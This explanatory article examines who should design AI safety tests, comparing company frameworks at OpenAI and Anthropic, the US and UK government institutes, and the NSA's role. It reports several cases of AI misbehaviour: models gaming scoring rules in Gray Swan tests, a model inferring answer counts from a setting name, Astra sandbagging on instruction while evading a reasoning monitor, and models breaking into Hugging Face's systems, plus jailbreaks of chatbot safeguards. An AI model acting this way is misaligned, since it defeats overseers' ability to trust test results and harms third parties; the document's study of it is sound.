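# Who should design AI safety tests: companies, government institutes or intelligence agencies

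## What an AI safety test is and who makes them today

An AI safety test, or evaluation, is a planned procedure for measuring what an AI model can do, what it tends to do, or how well its safeguards hold. Companies use the results to decide whether to release a model and with what restrictions, and governments increasingly want to see them too. Some evaluations measure capability, such as whether a model can find a security hole in a program. Others measure propensity, which is how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. In red-teaming, testers try to get past a model's safeguards as an attacker would. Uplift studies measure how much a model helps people by comparing those who have it with those who have only an ordinary resource such as web search.

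There is no settled method for testing AI safety. Early in 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US civilian measurement agency, asked for comments on draft guidance for one narrow kind of evaluation. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* conceded that consistent practices were "only beginning to emerge". Test writers therefore have considerable freedom, and their choices can make the same model look safe or dangerous. That is why who writes the tests has become a political question, above all in the United States, where the companies, a small civilian centre and an intelligence agency now all have some part in writing them.

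### Five decisions in the design of a test

Someone designing a test of whether a new model is dangerously good at hacking starts by defining the danger. "Hacking" covers both a teenager who wants working ransomware and a foreign military service that wants to stay unnoticed inside a power company's network for a year, and a model might help the teenager a great deal and the service hardly at all. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, says in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) that evaluators should define precisely what they are measuring before they choose any tasks, and should state what they have left out.

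The designer then needs tasks that stand in for the danger. Testers can't let a model attack a real power company, so they give it short puzzles in which it must find a string of text inside a deliberately weak program, or a simulated office network that it must cross in many steps. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which testers use to compare models. One example is DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI published in October 2026, as reported in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. A benchmark can be a poor substitute for the real danger, since a model that solves every puzzle may still fail to cross a large network. Once all the best models score near the top, testers can no longer use the benchmark to tell them apart. Models also learn from enormous amounts of text, and if that text includes the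 questions, a high score may reflect memory. The usual remedy is a held-out test, whose questions the designer keeps from developers so that nobody can train a model on them.

Test designers decide how hard to push the model and how to count its successes, and outsiders easily overlook these choices. Elicitation is the effort to draw out a model's full ability during a test, by prompting, tools or further training. Much of it happens in the harness, the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and attempts. The International Network warns that evaluators can badly underestimate a model if elicitation is weak. They can also overestimate it by tuning the set-up too closely to the test. The counting rule alone can change the result greatly. Suppose a model breaks into the simulated network in one attempt out of five. Its chance of passing is 20% if the designer allows one attempt,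 but about 89% (1 − 0.8¹⁰) if the designer allows ten independent attempts and counts a single success as a pass.

A scoring rule may also have gaps, and some models exploit them to get a high score without doing the task. A tester who reads only the final scores would miss this cheating. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, from December 2026, reports that in 25 scenarios built by the testing company Gray Swan, the cheating rate ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

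The threshold is the test result at which a company or government treats a model as dangerous enough to need extra measures. If the threshold were 50%, the imaginary hacking model would score below it under the one-attempt rule and far above it under the ten-attempt rule. FedScoop reported that the best models answered roughly 67% of the DualChem questions correctly. Whether that is alarming depends on what a person could do with the answers and how much risk someone is willing to accept.

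Finally, the designer decides whether the results go to the developer alone, a government, prospective customers or everyone. Results and methods can go to different readers. For example, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit office of the US Congress, disclosed in November 2026 that its investigators had got past the safeguards of four well-known chatbots in less than 12 hours of testing each. It withheld the prompts that worked, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*.

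### Dividing the decisions

A single body can make all five decisions, as a developer does when it writes a hacking test for its own use. For the US government's hacking test, several bodies share them. President Trump chose the danger in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which he signed on 2 June 2026 and which was published in the Federal Register. Under the order, the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency develop the benchmark and need only consult NIST. The director of the NSA sets the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The benchmark is classified, and officials share assessments with developers "as appropriate". A company and the NSA could therefore both test the same model competently for hacking and reach opposite conclusions, because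 they had different attackers in mind or set different thresholds.

Designing a test, running it and acting on the result are separate jobs. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) compares AI testing with the work of the US road safety agency, which does nearly all of this for cars. The agency crashes them into walls, publishes the data and prescribes national standards. For AI, the jobs are split between agencies and developers. Under the executive order, agencies design the benchmark, and developers may volunteer a model for up to 30 days before its release to other trusted partners. The developer still decides whether to release the model, since the order creates no licensing requirement.

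Governments can still act in other ways. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking ability. The GAO, by contrast, designed and ran its own tests but has no power to keep a model off the market. Someone can therefore support government tests without supporting government licences, or support strict regulation that relies on tests from outside government.

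### The bodies that write tests

Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind test their own models, usually long before anyone else has access to them. Some outsiders also choose and pay for their own tests, so the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) goes too far when it says that safety claims about AI rest entirely on tests that companies produce or on outside assessors whom companies pick. Outside testers in the United States do, however, generally need the developer's cooperation to test an unreleased model.

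The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of NIST, is the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of risks such as hacking and biological and chemical weapons, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. ABC News puts CAISSI's allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

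That counterpart is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's testing body. Besides testing models, it maintains Inspect, a software package for running evaluations that includes many public benchmarks, so it also influences testers with no connection to the British government.

The NSA is the US intelligence agency that intercepts foreign communications and helps protect the government's most sensitive networks. It wants access to "all" AI models, DiMolfetta reported in August 2026 (*NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). The agency's deputy director did not say which companies had joined the government's voluntary testing programme.

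Independent evaluators, such as Gray Swan and the non-profit research group METR, are separate from both the developer and the government. Gray Swan says it pays for its public assessments itself and controls the conclusions, though UA.News reports that it has written 12 safety tests with Nvidia, whose models it rates. Some people in the field also want embedded evaluators, who would have continuing access to a developer's internal models, data and staff.

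Standards bodies mostly write rules about how to test and leave the test questions to others. The International Organization for Standardization writes international rules, CEN and CENELEC write them for Europe, and NIST publishes voluntary guidance in the United States. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) summarises the three stages in NIST's draft for benchmark tests: define objectives and select benchmarks, run the evaluation, then analyse and report the results. In August 2026 NIST published another draft, for organisations that want to assemble their own tests, and asked readers to help define "testing" and "evaluation".

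### Events from November 2023 to December 2026

- November 2023: The United Kingdom and the United States each founded an AI Safety Institute, the first government bodies of the kind. The American one arose from an executive order of President Biden, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*.
- November 2024: Governments formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which later replaced "safety" in its name with "measurement, evaluation and science".
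- January and February 2025: President Trump rescinded Biden's order, but the American institute survived. The British one became the AI Security Institute.
- 3 June 2025: The US institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its main role seemed "more or less the same", in the judgement of FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*.
- April 2026: CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, as NIST records. In the same month the centre got a new director and lost him within days.
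- June 2026: Trump signed Executive Order 14409.
- July 2026: OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems. NIST opened a programme that scores models on data they have never seen, described in PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*.
- 3 August 2026: The White House finalised its voluntary hacking tests. An official did not immediately say what metrics the government would use or how it would report results, according to Rozen (2026), in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*.
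- Late September 2026: Leading AI companies signed a White House accord that commits them to work with independent auditors. Trump also ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", as told in Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*.
- October 2026: CAISI was by now CAISSI. The administration planned to move three of its senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which relays a report by The Information.
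- November 2026: ABC News carried a report that CAISSI had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Ten days later the GAO released its chatbot tests.
- 4 December 2026: Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, called for independent evaluators to have access to developers' internal systems, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*.

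### Four positions and three disputes

Supporters of company-designed tests argue that the people who built a model know best what it can do and how to elicit those abilities, and that they can test it during training. The case for civilian institutes is that a public body with technical staff has no product to sell and can compare rival companies using the same method. Those who favour intelligence agencies point out that these agencies know how real attackers work and can build tests from material they could never publish. Advocates of independent evaluators want tests designed by people who answer to neither shareholders nor a president.

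Few testers have both expertise and freedom from conflicts of interest. A developer knows its model best but also has the most money at stake in the result. Government testers face other pressures, and ABC News reports that critics fear CAISSI's closer ties to the White House could lead it to alter or mute findings in deference to the industry. Independent evaluators may depend on the companies for access, income or both.

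The parties split differently over whether tests should be public or secret. Outside scientists can check a published test and find its mistakes, but developers can train their models on it, and a detailed test of hacking or chemistry may teach an attacker something. A secret test avoids both problems, but everyone else has to take the result on trust. The White House withheld its voluntary framework as well as the test questions. It had still not released the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

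The remaining dispute is over how designers who disagree could arrive at common tests. One agency could impose them, a legislature could name a body to write them, or companies and institutes in several countries could converge on them through shared guidance. So far, the International Network's guide covers how to choose and run existing tests, but it expressly leaves out the hardest part, which is building new tests and interpreting the results.

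## The case for tests designed by the companies

One argument for tests designed by the companies is that a developer can test a model while still training it. In early August 2026 OpenAI ran hacking tests on Astra, an unreleased model, and within days concluded that it could not rule out the highest danger level in its own safety rules. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A government institute would first have needed to know that the model existed, and then to negotiate access. Early testing matters because a model can do harm before its release, as OpenAI's models did when they broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives that break-in as one of the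 company's reasons for strengthening safeguards at every stage of training.

Developers also know how to interpret a model's answers. They train models to refuse dangerous requests, so a low score on a test of dangerous knowledge may mean only that the model declined to answer. On one set of biology questions, Astra scored 63%, below the 80% that OpenAI treats as a warning. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). A developer can also test a "helpful-only" version of the model, which does not refuse. Outsiders can test that version only if the developer shares it, as OpenAI did with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks.

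Some tests depend on material that only the developer has. OpenAI measures whether its models could speed up AI research partly by giving them 41 real bugs that arose in its own experiments and took experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Its model Astra scored 78%. Developers also have more computing power and time than outside testers. In one hacking test, OpenAI let Astra work for 29 hours with up to 64 subordinate agents. UK AISI had limited time to study how easily monitors could follow Astra's reasoning, and could not complete the part of its evaluation in which the model carries out tasks.

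Companies can also replace a bad test quickly. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public benchmark built from 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the answers in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead used a different published flaw that it recalled. OpenAI built a new version from 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Some dated from August, and OpenAI reported results on 1 September. If a regulation had named ExploitBench as the official test, changing it would probably have taken far longer. Similarly, Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance in 2024 because, according to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the most accurate ones changed too often for its board to approve each one.

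### From danger to decision at OpenAI

OpenAI's current safety rules, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), show how a company turns a danger into a test and then a decision. They cover biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves AI, and describe a "High" and a "Critical" level for each. A model is High in biology if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known severe threat. It is Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole engineering process without a person.

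To turn the High level into a test, OpenAI has to guess what stops a novice today. It hypothesizes that the main obstacle is laboratory skill, especially skill learned by doing. It therefore uses four sets of questions about experiments that have gone wrong and sets a warning score for each based on how human experts perform.

| Test | Basis of the warning score | Warning score | Astra | Astra, refusals counted as correct |
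|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology problems (322 questions) | About the 80th percentile of 36 virology experts | 31% | 56% | 63% |
| Published lab procedures (108 questions) | 80th percentile of 19 scientists with PhDs | 54% | 41% | 45% |
| Hands-on knowledge (60 questions) | The experts' most common answers | 80% | 63% | 90% |
| Unpublished lab procedures (156 questions) | 80th percentile of 12 scientists with PhDs | 36% | 48% | 63% |

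Astra exceeded the warning score on three of the four tests, and OpenAI treated it as High. That classification also depends on OpenAI's judgment. OpenAI thinks two of the tests may have become too easy to be informative, and says studies of people working in real laboratories could still change its conclusion.

The Critical level for hacking is harder to test with a list of questions. A model reaches it if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. OpenAI's experts had Astra attack a widely used browser and an operating system in a laboratory. They supervised it for safety but could not give it ideas. Astra had a working attack on the browser after 29 hours, but the experts then found that this copy lacked some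 of the public version's defences. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It broke into the operating system's core within 12 hours. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI declared Astra Critical based on this evidence and the benchmark scores.

The decision to release a model follows a separate procedure. As OpenAI explained when it updated the framework, its Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, reviews one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, then makes a recommendation to the company's leaders, who decide. They judged Astra's safeguards sufficient, and OpenAI released the model on 3 September, two days after declaring it Critical. Because of the Critical label, OpenAI delayed parts of the work and restricted the model's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

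### Anthropic's written arguments

Anthropic relies less on fixed scores. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, describes dangerous abilities in words, as OpenAI's framework does. It doesn't specify which evaluations will show that a model has them. Every three to six months, Anthropic has its staff compile test results and other evidence into a Risk Report, which must explain why the company thinks the remaining risk is acceptable.

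Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. In September 2026 it judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1, meaning that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, but not CB-2, which would require it to do the work of rare experts. Anthropic had come to the same conclusion about Claude Opus 5, and it kept the protections it already used for an earlier model, including software that blocks dangerous conversations and security measures against theft of the model. If a model reached CB-2, Anthropic would have to apply protections at least as strong to a wider range of uses.

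Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the risk assessment is adequate. The company must commission an outside review only if a report covers a model that could dramatically speed up research and the report's public version omits important information. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, the power to request further reviews and approve the reviewers.

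This method lets Anthropic consider evidence that a fixed score would miss, but it also relies more on judgement. When the company assessed Claude Opus 4.6 in February, it decided that the model had not reached the threshold for automating AI research. It admitted that ruling this out required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like".

### California's SB 53

California has built a law around frameworks of this kind. After Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, an expert group recommended a "trust but verify" approach in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). Legislators then passed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the act left out some of the earlier bill's most controversial provisions, such as a required way to shut models down.

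Since January 2026, large developers have had to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, according to the lawyer Tam's summary of the law in *United States*. They must also put the frameworks into practice, but they still write the frameworks themselves. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices meet legal requirements, and it says its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond them. Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework for its legal duties. Each company therefore has some choice over which of its promises become legal obligations.

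In *Trust but Verify*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) assessed California's approach a year after the law passed. They accept the companies' claim to expertise. They argue that AI changes so fast that early rules may be useless and late ones may leave people unprotected, so it makes sense for companies to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them. But they also think California must strengthen the system for evaluating models and make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The state still has to settle how detailed company frameworks should be, since a company can follow a vague framework while changing almost anything about its tests. One of the study's authors has since joined Anthropic and one of its advisers OpenAI.

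California has since done more on the "verify" half. In September 2026 Governor Newsom signed two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, that regulate AI auditors and create a state credential for organisations that check AI systems. Developers do not have to hire an auditor, but an audit can reduce their legal liability, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. In November he recommended that the state, rather than the companies, set baseline standards. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) describes his proposal for independent testing at every stage, including training. If legislators adopt it, the companies will lose much of their advantage in timing.

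### Companies as judges of their own models

The obvious objection is that a company gains from passing its own test and also decides which dangers to test for. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk in April 2025. An OpenAI model could now become extremely good at manipulating people without reaching any threshold in the framework.

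While assessing Astra, OpenAI retired two of its three tests for Critical biology and introduced three new ones. It admitted that setting thresholds for the new tests was difficult, and it relied partly on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra fell below the threshold on all four current tests. OpenAI had good reasons for the changes. For instance, early versions of the model had used the name of a software setting to work out how many correct answers to look for in one old test. Astra also scored far below the thresholds on both retired tests, so replacing them did not change the result. But a company with worse motives could change its tests in the same way, and outsiders would struggle to tell the difference.

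Companies also interpret their own rules. In February 2026, safety experts claimed that OpenAI had failed to add safeguards its framework required for GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the High level in hacking. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability. Fortune (2026) pointed out that the models that broke into Hugging Face reportedly operated on their own for days, which would seem to meet that condition. No outside body could settle the argument. By August, OpenAI was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

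Competition can push a company to weaken its commitments even if its tests are good. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise that, whatever its rivals did, it would not train or release models without adequate safeguards. It now commits to delay a highly capable model for safety if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, and only while it believes it has a significant lead. It also promises to match its competitors' precautions if all of them have strong ones. Anthropic argues that if it paused alone, the least careful developers would set the pace. In April it added that it could still pause whenever it saw fit. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the company broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Anthropic's worry about competition is reasonable, but it weakens the case for company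 tests, since a threshold offers little protection if crossing it no longer obliges the company to stop.

The R&D Automation Index raises a different problem. Anthropic designed it to estimate how much of the company's AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic put the share at under 1% in February and 26% in August. The company decided what counts as leading and acknowledged using its own models to make the ratings, so the index will be wrong if those models misjudge Claude's contribution. It is also unclear which way Anthropic's interests would bias the figure, because a high one might impress investors, while a low one would suggest that the company was further from its threshold for automated research.

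Even the claim that developers know their models best is now less certain. OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read Astra's written reasoning caught less than 11% of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of those made by the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch such behaviour reliably. The experiment doesn't show that Astra hides its abilities without being told to, but a developer that cannot detect deliberate underperformance has less reason to trust a low score.

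### The companies' replies

Companies can answer that the public knows about many of these weaknesses because the companies disclosed them. OpenAI reported Astra's ability to underperform secretly and its own doubts about ExploitBench. After the release, it corrected some medical scores and added a warning that a lack of failures in its alignment tests did not prove the model was reliable elsewhere. In 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late and that some tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques. It responded to the delay by extending the interval between evaluations from three months to six. Anthropic said this would avoid rushed work, but it also shows how easily a company can loosen a rule it has just broken.

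They also point to outside testers. OpenAI gave Astra to Irregular, a security company, which found that the model solved 86 of 226 problems involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, but OpenAI still declared the model Critical based on its own experts' work. The company's tests therefore led to a harsher verdict than Irregular's results alone would have supported. This is good evidence that a company can report bad news about its own product, but weaker evidence that it would do so if the label prevented a release.

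Company tests often include much outside work. SecureBio supplied the virology questions in OpenAI's biology assessment, and OpenAI took four of its automated hacking tests from public benchmarks. The company's power is mostly to choose among such tests, set the thresholds and decide how to act on the results.

Anthropic accepts that somebody else should have part of that power. It says in its policy that the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to decide which developers must argue for the safety of their models and whether the arguments are good enough. It has also circulated a draft federal bill. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, says the bill aims to let the Commerce Department, backed by an independent evaluator's assessment, ask a court to block a dangerous model with insufficient safeguards. He also supports common federal standards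 for disclosing tests. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi replies that the draft would override state laws without replacing them with a strong enough federal standard. Cimino says Anthropic plans to revise that part and make clearer that states would keep a role in setting standards for independent evaluators.

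## The case for tests designed by civilian government institutes

A civilian government institute has no model to sell, so it loses nothing when a model tests badly. It can also test rival companies' models under the same conditions. NIST already does this for facial recognition. Since 2017, developers have voluntarily submitted programs to NIST, which ranks them by how accurately they identify people of different sexes, ages and racial backgrounds. Buyers can use the rankings to choose a product. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025) argues that an institute within NIST could do the same for general AI models, and that public results would give companies a financial reason to make their models safer.

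Some critics of AI regulation also like the idea. Hyperdimensional's *On the US AI Safety Institute*, a blog post from early 2025, argues that the institute should keep its staff and get more money, though its author opposed much of the Biden administration's AI policy. He imagines a hospital's technology chief who wants to buy an AI system. Her state regulator has told her, in effect, to do a good job and write a report about it, but neither of them knows what a good job would be. In his view, more paperwork won't solve this, but better measurement might. He also thought an institute without regulatory powers could do little of the harm he feared from regulators.

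Institutes can also consult experts elsewhere in government, some of whom cannot legally discuss what they know with a company. Institutes can publish their findings too. In November 2024 the American institute released its tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model. According to Brookings, researchers had got past the model's safeguards with publicly known jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat safeguards). A month later the institute compared OpenAI's o1 with four other models and found it better in some areas and worse in others. Senator Budd (2026), a Republican, argues that such open findings help other researchers, and that the centre's work on the Chinese company DeepSeek helps American businesses avoid unsafe models.

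### How CAISSI gets access to models

The institute that became CAISI signed its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, gaining access to each company's major new models before and after release. It added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind*. It had also renegotiated the older agreements to reflect instructions from the commerce secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan. A spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* confirmed that the OpenAI and Anthropic partnerships were continuing under updated terms.

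Developers frequently give the centre versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none, so that refusals don't hide what a model can do. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, so the centre can use material that it cannot show the developer. Experts from other agencies may take part in the tests, and they regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, which the centre convenes to work on AI and national security. The centre shares information with the developer, which can choose whether to use it to improve its product.

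NIST reports that by May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that companies had not yet released. The centre has published only a few assessments, so most of this work seems to have stayed inside government. The unpublished work may have informed officials and developers, but it can't have helped the hospital's technology chief.

### An assessment of a Chinese model

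The centre can assess models that anyone can download. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published under the centre's earlier name, CAISI, covers one such model, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June. Z.ai had claimed that the model's coding ability was roughly between that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8.

The centre ran GLM-5.2 on its own rented servers with the settings Z.ai recommends. It checked the set-up by reproducing two of Z.ai's own benchmark results. It then compared the model with American ones on nine benchmarks, including these five:

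| Benchmark | Task | Questions public? | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Attack known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine | Yes | 21.4 ± 0.9 | 38.1 ± 1.1 | 40.7 ± 1.1 |
| CTF-Archive Diamond | Solve hacking puzzles | Yes | 39.3 ± 2.9 | 48.4 ± 3.0 | 70.5 ± 2.7 |
| PortBench | Rewrite a program in another language | No | 41.7 ± 4.5 | 60.7 ± 4.0 | 78.0 ± 2.6 |
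| SWE-bench Verified | Fix real software bugs | Yes | 75.3 ± 2.0 | 87.1 ± 1.5 | 81.0 ± 1.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | Yes | 91.4 ± 2.0 | 90.9 ± 2.0 | 95.5 ± 1.5 |

The scores are percentages, and each margin is one standard error, so a 95% confidence interval is about twice as wide on each side. GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 are therefore indistinguishable on the science questions, but chance is unlikely to explain the 19-point gap on PortBench. The centre wrote PortBench and keeps it private, so Z.ai could not have trained GLM-5.2 on its tasks. The gap is good evidence that Z.ai's claim was too generous, though PortBench covers only one kind of programming.

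CAISI combined the benchmarks into one measure using item response theory, a method that examiners use to estimate students' ability and the difficulty of questions together. It assumes that a model of ability θ completes a task of difficulty δ with probability 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)). CAISI estimated these values from 35 models' results on 15 benchmarks. On its published scale, an increase of 400 points in ability multiplies the odds of success by ten. If one model has an even chance of completing a task, a model 400 points higher would succeed about 91% of the time.

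By this measure GLM-5.2 was about as capable as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. The centre had put DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese model, about eight months behind the leading American models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. A single scale makes such comparisons easy, but it doesn't show that GLM-5.2 had nearly caught up in science and was far behind in software.

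Some of the centre's choices make it easier to compare models than to find each one's limit. It gave every model the same modest computing budget, and it notes that its SWE-bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other testers'. When government testers use a public benchmark, their results can also be affected by its faults. The centre's hacking comparison relies partly on ExploitBench, which OpenAI later suspected Astra had partly memorised.

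For the safeguard tests, the centre ran the American models with the filtering software that their public versions have. It ran GLM-5.2 with no added filters, because people who download the model would run it that way. That is a sensible choice for judging a downloadable model, but Z.ai's own online service might have done better. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, but none of ten tasks that involved building working attacks without an openly malicious request. It answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did. But the centre also reported that none of 31 publicly known attacks hijacked GLM-5.2 while it was working with emails and documents, which an assessment meant only to discredit a Chinese product would probably have left out.

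### "The Last Ones"

UK AISI has gone further in designing its own tests. It built "The Last Ones" to measure more than separate hacking puzzles can. In this test, a model must complete a 32-step attack to take over a simulated company network, which UK AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, was the first to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of ten runs. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. AISI later reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three. Kimi K3, a Chinese model that the British and American institutes tested together, completed the attack in one of ten runs, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

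Ten runs are a small sample, so a model that would succeed half the time over thousands of runs could easily succeed in three of the ten, or seven. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of long-run success rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. The intervals below use the Clopper–Pearson method, which is standard for small samples and assumes that the runs are independent and equally likely to succeed.

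| Successes in ten runs | Model | 95% confidence interval for the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any model that fails all ten runs | 0% to 31% |
| 1 | Kimi K3 | 0.3% to 45% |
| 3 | Claude Mythos Preview (earlier version), GPT-5.5 | 7% to 65% |
| 6 | Claude Mythos Preview (later version) | 26% to 88% |

Ten runs can establish that a model is able to do something. Mythos Preview took over the network, so it is clearly capable of such an attack, and for a dangerous ability that may be the most important finding. Even if its success rate were only 7%, the bottom of the interval, someone who made ten attempts would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once. Ten failures would be less informative, because a model that failed every run could still have a success rate of 31%.

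Ten runs are also too few to rank similar models. The later version of Mythos Preview succeeded twice as often as the earlier one, but if the two were equally good, a gap at least that large would appear about 37% of the time (by Fisher's exact test). To have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 30% to 60%, the institute would need about 42 runs of each version. That would be expensive because, according to the technology news site The Decoder, each run could use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

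UK AISI concluded that later versions of the same model can meaningfully change its estimates of what AI can do. Its evidence included more than the difference between three and six. The later version also completed "Cooling Tower", a second simulated network that no model had completed before, in three of ten runs. The average number of steps completed is also useful, because it distinguishes a model that almost finished from one that got nowhere. But the steps in a run are not independent, since a model that gets stuck early never reaches the later ones. Ten runs of 32 steps therefore provide much less information than 320 separate tests would.

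More runs would not remove the other uncertainties. The models were still improving when they reached the token limit, so an attacker who could afford more tokens might do better than the institute did. A real company might also be harder to attack. UK AISI describes its simulated networks as small and undefended, and gives the model access to them at the start. A 60% success rate on "The Last Ones" is therefore not an estimate of a model's chance of taking over a bank's network.

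### Access, money and leadership

Both institutes rely on the goodwill of the companies they test. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in July 2026, nobody in the US government or at the leading AI companies is legally required to listen to the American centre. The centre had apparently tested Anthropic's most advanced models days before the administration blocked them in June. Its findings seem to have had little influence on that decision or on the later one to allow the models back. UK AISI has no direct regulatory powers either, but its effects have been more visible. The documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with their mid-2026 models list several weaknesses that UK AISI found and none that the American centre found.

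Money may explain part of the difference. CAISSI's regular allocation is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget. Transformer reports that the British budget is almost six times as large, because it counts half of a two-year, $10 million federal loan that raised CAISSI's 2026 funding to about $15 million. It also reports that UK AISI has more than three times as many staff. With so little money, the American centre cannot build many simulations like "The Last Ones" or run them often enough to get precise results. It does have able staff, including its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on aligning models.

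The centre also lost two directors in 2026. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, lasted four days in April. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House removed him after realising where he had worked. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the head of NIST took over as acting director. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that a Commerce Department official said Fall's appointment had always been temporary. Even so, Burns's removal was a warning to the staff. A civilian institute has no commercial stake in a test's result, but its leaders can lose their jobs for political reasons.

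### The halt on model assessments

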